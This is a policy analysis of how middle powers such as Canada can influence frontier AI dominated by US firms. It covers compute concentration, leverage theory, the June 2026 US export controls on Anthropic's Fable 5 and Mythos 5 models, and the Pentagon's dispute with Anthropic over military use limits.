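# Middle powers and frontier AI: what countries such as Canada can influence when a few US firms lead

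## Why frontier AI is concentrated and what leverage means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each of which can write software, summarise a contract or work through a physics problem. A handful of companies, most of them American, train these models, and customers in other countries pay to use them over the internet. Those customers' access depends on the companies and on the US government, which can decide who abroad may buy. Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and the members of the European Union use these models but do not build any as capable, and it is unclear how much influence that leaves them.

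### Who builds frontier models

Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. This takes computing power, usually called compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The same kind of chips then run the finished model for customers.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and that other companies can build into many products. This class includes frontier models, but also many models far behind the frontier. California's Senate Bill 53 uses a narrower category, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred trillion trillion calculations (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power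 Jurisdictions*, 2026).

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's chips and spending, covers five of the top frontier developers (companies that train frontier models). They are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, and all five are American or American-owned. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could use computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip the industry uses as a standard unit of comparison. SpaceXAI, probably the smallest of the five, could use the equivalent of about 600,000. These estimates have wide margins of error, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

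Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba lead in open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough compute can run it without asking permission. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes the best Chinese ones as near-frontier and very cheap to obtain. The frontier premium is the gap in usefulness between the best models and these cheap or open alternatives. Losing access to the leading American models would be an inconvenience for a country if the premium is small, but could affect its hospitals, banks and cyber defences if the premium is large.

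Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a rougher picture of where models come from. It counts "notable" models, which Epoch AI selects for technical advances, citations or historical importance. As of February 2026, the list included 50 models from 2025 from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France and Britain. The list has since grown, and according to Brookings, South Korea's science ministry now puts the 2025 totals at 59 for the United States, 35 for China and eight for South Korea. Notable is a looser standard than frontier, so these counts, if anything, overstate how much frontier work the countries at the bottom do.

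### Why so few can build them

The first obstacle is cost, which keeps rising. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate that the cost of frontier AI is multiplying by 2 to 3.5 each year. At the lower rate, paying for a frontier model in three years would take eight times the budget needed today, and at the higher rate more than forty times.

A country that wants to build frontier AI would also need to fund more than one training run. OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion on compute in 2025 and Anthropic about $6.8 billion, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Roughly half of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to research and development, and the rest to serving customers. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A government that budgets only for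 the final run therefore leaves out most of the work needed to make it succeed.

Very few countries can raise that much money. According to Stanford HAI, private investment in AI companies in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States, $12.4 billion in China, $5.9 billion in Britain, $4.4 billion in France and $4.3 billion in Canada. Britain, France, Canada, Germany, Australia, South Korea and Japan together had about $24 billion, a twelfth of the American total and less than the $40 billion OpenAI raised in a single funding round that March.

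The 23-to-1 ratio between American and Chinese private investment exaggerates the real gap because it leaves out China's state-backed "guidance funds", which put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. China's closeness to the frontier is therefore poor evidence that a country can get there on a few billion dollars.

Much of the American money goes into buildings and chips. Brookings reports that Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, a large part of it for AI. These are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run data centres on a global scale, and most rent out computing power as a cloud service. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers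 owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024.

Customs records and production data suggest that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Woodward and Rogoyski put the share of compute that the two countries control, wherever it is located, at about 90 per cent. Location and control differ because American hyperscalers often build abroad, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A Microsoft data centre in Quebec, for example, would count as Canadian by location but American by control. This is one reason why people who agree on the need for sovereign AI, meaning AI capacity that a country controls itself, can disagree about what it requires. Some would accept servers located in the country,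 while others want domestic ownership of the servers, the models or even the chips.

Almost no country can gain full control of the chips used for AI. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia's designs account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) that chip production had become a binding constraint on new data centres. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about two and a half times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that pace holds, a national computing project that takes two years from approval to opening will open when the world is adding computing power about six times as fast as when the project was approved.

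Of the inputs to frontier AI, middle-sized countries have done best on talent, but Canada's record shows that talent can be worth little without the other inputs. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Richard Sutton in Edmonton did much of the founding research behind modern AI. Hinton's student Ilya Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI in California. In *Canada's place at the AI frontier* (Forster, 2026), Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser in the Canadian prime minister's office, says that almost every other Western country loses talent to Silicon Valley. The pull may be weakening, since Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 per cent since 2017. But a researcher who stays in Montreal still needs chips to train a large model, and American companies own most of them.

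### What makes a country a middle power

The term "middle power" has never had a settled meaning in diplomacy. Scholars have classified states by military and material strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions and how their governments describe themselves. Canada and Australia are the usual examples.

Writers on AI use "middle power" more narrowly. Some apply it to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues classify jurisdictions by whether they host a frontier developer rather than by wealth, partly because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers. A host government can regulate a model during training, while other governments have to wait until the model reaches their territory and can then use only their market, regional influence and rules. Here, a middle power is a country or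 bloc with real economic or diplomatic weight that hosts no independent frontier developer.

France and Canada are borderline cases under that definition. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models, and Schwab and colleagues exclude them only because outside estimates of their training compute fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In September 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, named France, Canada, China and the United States as the four countries at the forefront of AI. Mullin responded in Forster's article that China and the United States are "in a league of their own", with a good case for placing Canada and France in the next tier. The spending figures support Mullin's view. They also show a weakness in the compute test, since the threshold stays fixed while the leaders advance, and Mistral or Cohere could cross it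 without getting any closer to the frontier.

Britain is harder to classify. Google DeepMind is a frontier developer based in London, but Google owns it, and Stanford HAI counts its models as Google's in the tally by company. British law applies to DeepMind's offices and staff, but the parent company, which presumably supplies most of the chips DeepMind trains on, is based in California. Under the definition used here, Britain is a middle power because DeepMind is not independent, though Britain has more frontier expertise within its borders than any other country in the group.

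### How leverage works

Leverage is the ability to change another party's decision because it would lose something by refusing you. The economist Albert Hirschman explained how trade creates leverage in a 1945 study of how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain power over its neighbours. Trade can benefit both sides but benefit one much more, and the side that would suffer more if it stopped is open to pressure.

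*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) describes the simplest form of leverage. Country A supplies something that country B needs and threatens to stop unless B does as it asks. B complies if it would lose less by giving in than by going without the supply and using the best substitute it can find. The threat is therefore weak when B has good substitutes, however large the trade is.

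The same reasoning applies when a country pressures a company. Suppose a middle power threatens to bar a developer from its market unless the developer submits each new model for safety testing. If sales there earn the developer $500 million a year and the testing would cost $50 million, it should agree. But suppose chips are scarce, and the developer could use the same computing capacity to earn $480 million from customers elsewhere. Leaving would then cost it only $20 million, less than the testing would, so it leaves. These numbers are hypothetical, but chips really are scarce, so the size of a country's market can be a misleading guide to its bargaining power. The developer might still accept testing if it takes a longer view, since a market it gives up during a shortage may be hard to win back when supply recovers.

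A ban would also hurt the country that imposes it. If its firms and public services would be $1 billion a year worse off with the next-best model, the developer can reasonably doubt that the government will impose the ban or keep it in place. An open-weight model almost as good as the best would reduce that loss and make the threat of a ban more credible. The developer might also change its decision if ten countries made the same demand together, because it would have fewer customers elsewhere.

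A party that controls several things can threaten to withhold all of them at once. Clayton and colleagues give the example of China's Belt and Road Initiative, which bundles loans, construction projects and access to manufactured goods, so a borrower who defaults risks losing all three. The United States also controls several things that middle powers rely on. Brookings warns that if middle powers tried to build an independent position in AI, Washington could attach licence conditions to advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or bring security relationships into the dispute. A disagreement over testing rules could therefore spread to these other areas.

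Control over a supply gives the most leverage when it is nearly complete. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that one of them can block everyone else. Clayton and colleagues argue that a power controlling 95 per cent of an input can dictate terms, but that its power falls quickly as its share shrinks, and at 85 per cent the target has enough of an alternative to resist. A medium-sized economy can withstand much of the coercion if a rival supplier has even a tenth of the market. Their main example is Russia, which developed its domestic payment system and connected to Chinese ones after Western sanctions in 2014, and felt the financial sanctions of 2022 less than many had expected.

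This is encouraging for middle powers because it suggests they can gain some freedom without matching the American companies, but it may apply only partly to AI. A second payment system is useful as soon as it moves money reliably, whereas a second-best model may be good enough for drafting letters but inadequate for finding the flaws in a power grid's software before an attacker does. Where the frontier premium is high, a tenth of the market could provide much less protection than the payments case implies. Someone must also have enough chips to run the alternative for a whole economy at short notice.

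Clayton and colleagues also conclude that a dominant power that coerces others too freely gives them a reason to pay for alternatives, and its network shrinks as they leave. The dominant power can therefore gain by committing to limit its coercion, and Clayton and colleagues interpret the postwar trade and financial institutions partly as commitments of this kind. The argument implies that middle powers have some influence in Washington if officials there believe they can leave, because their departure would shrink the US network.

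Leverage is hard to study because the most effective threats never have to be carried out. The target gives way first, often in private, so a record built from public disputes will tend to miss the pressure that worked best.

### Networks as weapons

Hirschman wrote about trade between pairs of countries. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines the global networks that carry money, goods and information. Such networks tend to develop a few hubs with far more connections than other points, and a government with legal authority over the hubs gains power over everyone who depends on them. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over the others in it.

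A government can use that position in two ways. With the "panopticon effect", it obliges the hubs to hand over information about the traffic passing through them. With the "chokepoint effect", it orders them to cut somebody off. Both require jurisdiction over the hubs and domestic institutions that can give the order, as Farrell and Newman show by comparing two networks. In financial messaging, the system banks use to arrange international transfers, the United States and its allies could both monitor traffic and exclude others, so long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could gather information without anyone's consent, but it had no institutions that could order another country's exclusion.

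The United States may be able to cut off other countries' access to frontier AI without its allies' agreement, because the leading developers and the cloud companies that host their models fall under American jurisdiction. It can do so through export controls, laws that require a company to get a government licence before supplying a technology to foreigners. In June 2026 an export control order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, and Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the state where a model is produced can revoke access within days, regardless of alliances. Surveillance has had less attention, but a ministry or bank outside the United States that uses a hosted model sends its documents to the company that runs it. A US court or agency may be able to make that company hand them over, much as Farrell and Newman described for internet firms.

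Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's older theory of interdependence was more hopeful. They argued that global networks have several hubs, that dependence usually runs both ways, and that unequal positions should even out as others fill the gaps. Positions in AI have not yet evened out, and the hyperscalers' share of compute has been rising. The evidence for mutual dependence is stronger. Brookings points out that American firms rely on Europe, Japan and South Korea for chipmaking equipment, memory and materials. Farrell, in *The Weaponized World Economy*, now argues that the United States must defend itself in a world where other powers have chokepoints of their own.

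Power over frontier AI may also lie with companies rather than governments. At Davos in January 2026, Carney told the middle powers to get "at the table" or end up "on the menu". Lindsay Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, replies that private companies got to the table first, and notes that Nvidia's market value is close to Germany's annual output. *Digital Disintegration* goes further, calling the leading firms "digital warlords" that set the terms of access to advanced AI. The comparison with Germany is weak because it compares a company's total market value with one year of a country's output, and Anthropic's compliance in June shows that a government can still make its own frontier developers obey. But the companies do decide what to build, who can test it and what to charge, so a middle power may have to persuade a company and then find that the US government can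 overrule that company.

Six possible sources of leverage recur in the cases of 2025 and 2026. Middle powers have markets that the companies want to sell in, and laws that can set conditions on selling there. Some have expertise that a developer values, such as the skill to find dangers in a model that the developer's own staff have missed. Some make supplies that American firms would struggle to replace. Alliances let several governments make the same demand at once. Alternatives, whether open-weight models or a national developer, reduce what a country would lose if bargaining failed.

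## June 2026: Washington cuts off foreign access to Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most capable models, and that night the company switched both off for everyone. The controls lasted eighteen days. Attempts by Canada, Britain and the European Union to regain access are a direct test of how much influence middle powers have in Washington over access to frontier models.

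### From partner access to a global shutdown

Anthropic announced a model called Mythos on 7 April but kept it off general sale because it could outdo human security experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, selected companies and agencies used it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. On 2 June the company added 150 organisations to the programme. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and colleagues, 2026) counts fifteen partner countries whose governments or institutions gained access. Canada's federal government was among the governments with access, Global News reported in *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). Anthropic made the EU an offer in early June after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s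 Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence to supply either model to any location outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it, and faced financial and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The order made no exception for allies or for Anthropic's foreign employees.

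The government said it was concerned that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to attack computer systems. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, had raised the warning. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic argued in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the reported method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find, and that recalling models on such grounds would halt new releases across the industry. The company accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence.

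Some observers suspected that the order continued the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over military use of its models. The administration justified the order by saying that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

Americans lost the models too because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers who bought access through the big cloud platforms lost it at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic regardless of who sold the service. The company's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

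The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* describes British hospitals and financial firms whose tools were suddenly disabled. This probably overstates the damage, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few organisations can have come to depend on it. Systems that automatically adopt the newest model were more exposed, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Most foreign customers only had to use Opus 4.8 in place of Fable 5 for less than three weeks. Government cyber defenders lost more, since Anthropic rated Mythos 5 above every other model at finding software flaws.

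Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The partners were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide the next day.

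Foreign users of Mythos 5 had to wait longer. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it was still working with the government to extend access to its international partners. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had released a newer version, which ENISA could not use.

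OpenAI faced a similar limit without a public order. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, its new GPT-5.6 models would go first to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step. Winter-Levy and colleagues say the government barred a public release and later removed the restriction. Foreign customers had less to protest than with Fable 5, since nobody had yet built anything on GPT-5.6. A government that wants to avoid a dispute with its allies may therefore prefer to hold a model back before release rather than recall it afterwards.

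### The law behind the letter

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on exports of "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. The bureau normally changes them by publishing a proposal and inviting comments. It can act faster by privately sending one company an "is informed" letter, which says that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction.

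The bureau has used these letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching China. Nvidia received some in 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the earlier letters typically concerned specific buyers who might be involved in weapons programmes. The letter to Anthropic applied to every foreign person.

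Bloomberg published that letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter's two legal grounds. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second covers exports that could help military intelligence services in listed countries, such as China and Russia, so it is an odd basis for cutting off a Canadian ministry. The letter did not specify the military intelligence use at issue.

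A more basic problem is that using a model over the internet may not be an export at all. US law covers some transfers in which nothing physical crosses a border. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its own office, the law can treat this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. Handing over a model's weights (its trained parameters) would fit that idea well, but Anthropic's customers never receive them. They send prompts to a server and get answers back.

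The bureau had itself concluded, in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the underlying technology stayed where it was. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote use by foreigners. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thought the bureau lacked this power.

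The government has two possible replies. The first is that giving a rival access to a model amounts to handing over the technology if the rival can use that access to copy much of what the model can do. A rival could do this through distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. *Harvard Law Review* disputes this argument because the rules on deemed exports already exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

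*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the other reply, that some individual answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they help someone build a tool for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking dangerous answers. To justify blocking every answer, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, which was the point in dispute. Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible, while Mayer Brown stresses how far it departs from past practice. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

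Weak legal grounds give other countries limited reassurance. Anthropic obeyed within hours, while a lawsuit can take months, and Congress could grant any missing authority by passing the bill.

The Biden administration had treated allies better in its AI Diffusion rule, issued in January 2025, days before it left office. The rule put model weights under export control for the first time, covering closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but not open-weight models. It also sorted countries into three groups, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe. Eighteen close allies received preferential access, countries under a US arms embargo faced an almost complete ban, and the rest could import only a limited amount of computing power. Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* lists Canada, Australia, Japan, France and Germany among the trusted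 countries.

Some allies in the middle group objected strongly. In May 2025, before the rule's main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation. The administration did not replace it with another framework.

The Diffusion rule controlled copies of the weights, so it would not have covered the June 2026 cutoff, which affected remote customers who never receive a copy. But it contained a published list of countries that Washington trusted, and an ally on the list could have asked why Washington had ignored it in an emergency order. Without the list, Canada had no formal status to appeal to, and the letter applied equally to Canadian and Chinese users.

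### A voluntary review that is hard to refuse

Ten days before the letter, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that set up a gentler way of checking new models. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), he had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. Chatham House says lobbying reportedly cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

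The order tells several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency, to develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to work with the agencies to find out whether a model in development passes the threshold. If it does, they give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release. The agencies had 60 days, or until the start of August, to design the system. According to the law firm Alston & Bird in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the order expressly disclaims any power to require licences or advance approval.

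The letter to Anthropic imposed a licence anyway, before the agencies had designed anything. An official then told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. Lawyers at HSF Kramer questioned how voluntary the review was, and the companies' behaviour suggests they doubted it too. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". On 30 June Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the evaluators, and computing power for their tests.

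Anthropic seems to have kept to this. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September, American testing bodies had received the model in advance and Britain's had not, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by The Next Web. Pre-release review had become normal practice for at least one leading developer within three months of an order that made it optional. A company that declines risks receiving another letter like the one in June. Allied governments have no comparable leverage over Anthropic and depend on it or Washington to tell them what the American testers find.

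### How allied governments reacted

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Évian, France, from 15 June, so the heads of several affected governments saw Trump within days of the cut-off. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was due to join them for a working lunch on AI.

Britain reportedly asked for an exemption for its citizens and companies. The Next Web reported that a source close to Trump had told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one. Another official said that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical", according to a newspaper story reposted as Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). This position has some logic, since a criminal could misuse a British account as easily as any other, but that is also true of American accounts, and the letter did not restrict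 American citizens.

Carney said on 14 June that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be doing something wrong if it failed to "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). At the summit, he compared the risk of relying on one supplier to the 2008 financial crisis.

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, criticised the American reaction more sharply, calling it "in some regards strictly nationalist", according to the Grenada Chronicle. He also announced that a group of democracies would discuss common standards for frontier models, with a ministerial meeting planned for September. Chatham House reports that the G7 also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries access to the most advanced models.

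The European Commission argued that security measures should not discriminate against trusted partners. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, challenged reporters to find a more trusted partner than Europe, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI takes centre stage at G7*. Otherwise the EU avoided a public quarrel and asked for closer cooperation, according to *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). It had reason to be cautious because it was about to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals.

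None of these reactions included a public threat to withhold anything from the United States. Britain wanted a favour, and Washington lost little beyond goodwill by refusing it. Carney and Regnier raised the possibility of buying less from American companies in future, but building alternatives takes years and the ban was already in force.

The legal scholar Théodore Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, because it may have reflected a genuine security concern. The evidence supports him on motive, because a government using the models to coerce its allies would have demanded something in return for access, and Washington did not. But the lack of a demand made the problem harder in one way for the affected countries, because they could not end the ban by making a concession. Only the US government and the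 American company could settle their dispute.

### What brought the models back

The timing suggests that allied protest had little effect. On the first day, before any ally had responded, an official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, and that this could happen within a few weeks. The controls ended two and a half weeks later.

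Anthropic, meanwhile, could offer the government a technical fix. Its representatives met Commerce officials and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, on 15 June. The company then trained an additional safeguard that blocked the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases, and government researchers tested it. When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he wrote that his department had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic also had a strong reason to settle because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove points out that investors would worry about a government that could switch off the company's products at will.

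American users and businesses pushed for the same outcome. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions, arguing that they hampered efforts to find and repair software flaws. The customer lawsuit added legal pressure. It is hard to tell how much the request or the lawsuit influenced the Commerce Department, and the agreement with Anthropic might have been enough without them.

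The different treatment of the two models suggests that allied governments carried little weight. Anthropic could not sort Fable 5's huge number of users by nationality, so Americans and foreigners lost access together and regained it together. Mythos 5 went to a known list of organisations, so the American ones were easy to separate. They regained access on 26 June, while foreign partners were still waiting in July. Any strong allied influence should have shown with Mythos 5, because Canada and the other partners had already passed Anthropic's selection process and wanted the model for defence.

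Foreign users of Fable 5 therefore regained access quickly partly because of a technical limitation, which may not protect them next time. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out which of their employees and contractors are foreign nationals and to prepare to block their access. If developers and their customers build these checks, a future order could cut off foreigners while leaving Americans connected, and far fewer American businesses would have a reason to complain.

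Foreign countries may still have mattered as a market. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had made it a goal for allies to build on American technology, and every warning about depending on American models made this harder. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials had indicated any relaxation would probably apply worldwide rather than to one country. Concern about the export market could explain this, but so could a dispute over safeguards, since fixing them would resolve the problem for every country.

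In its account of the settlement, Anthropic credits US agencies, Amazon and other companies but mentions no foreign government. Neither that account nor Lutnick's announcement shows what Macron, Carney or Starmer told Trump in private, or whether it changed anything. The allies may have helped end the ban a few days sooner, but there is better evidence that Anthropic's concessions ended it.

### Is this another GPS?

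Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate than the military one. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. In response, Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia restored GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that even close allies could never fully trust an American assurance that the signal would stay on.

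The case for an alternative is in one way stronger for AI than it was for satellite navigation. Europe built Galileo in case the US restricted GPS, but the US had already cut off access to AI models in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski also think assurances about AI are less credible than those about GPS, since the models belong to private firms with duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government. This argument is less convincing, because those shareholders want foreign revenue, which gives the firms a reason to keep foreign customers connected. The government caused the June cut-off, as it would have caused one with GPS.

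The comparison is weakest on cost. A good navigation system stays useful for many years, while a frontier model can lose its lead within months, and the cost of matching the leaders keeps multiplying. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is of the same order as the combined cost of the three rival satellite systems. Galileo was also slow. It began offering services in 2016, sixteen years after the United States stopped degrading the GPS signal, and a European frontier model on that schedule would arrive in the 2040s.

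Another of their precedents, encryption, suggests a cheaper option. During the 1990s, US law treated strong encryption as a weapon and limited its sale abroad. The methods spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and Washington had dismantled most of the controls by 2000. Other countries could copy the methods, so they did not need to build their own alternative as Europe had with Galileo.

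Open-weight models spread in the same way, while the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stay on servers that Anthropic controls. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, a new Chinese open-weight model, on a simulated attack against a company network. It succeeded once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. An open-weight model could probably have replaced Fable 5 for much everyday business use during the ban, but a national cyber agency that lost access to Mythos 5 would have had only a much weaker substitute.

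## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

Before the June 2026 export order concerning who could use Anthropic's models, the company and the Pentagon disagreed about how a customer could use them. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and strike targets on their own. The Pentagon would accept no limits except the law, and when Anthropic kept insisting on the assurances, the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether it could do so.

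### How the dispute began

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The usage policy for the military was looser than the one for ordinary customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence gathering, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the limits and could not see how the military used Claude. The Pentagon accepted the arrangement at first, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

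That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei, its chief executive, said Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough to limit surveillance, because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was never written to address.

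In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so the demand applied to Anthropic's competitors too. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

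Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

### What a supply-chain-risk designation does

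A supply-chain-risk designation lets an agency keep a supplier's products out of its information systems. Congress created the power because it feared hidden sabotage, such as malicious code in imported components. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government usually reserves the label for companies from adversary countries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

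Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws at once, and the difference in their wording later mattered in court. Section 3252, which dates from 2010 and covers the Pentagon's national security systems, applies where an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader. It applies where "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use.

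Both laws let the Pentagon refuse to buy from a company and stop its contractors from using that company on work the laws cover. Neither law gives the Pentagon control over a contractor's other business. The Justice Department accepted this limit for the 2010 law, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A defence contractor could still use Claude for its commercial customers, and could use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity went much further, and the government later conceded that no law authorised it.

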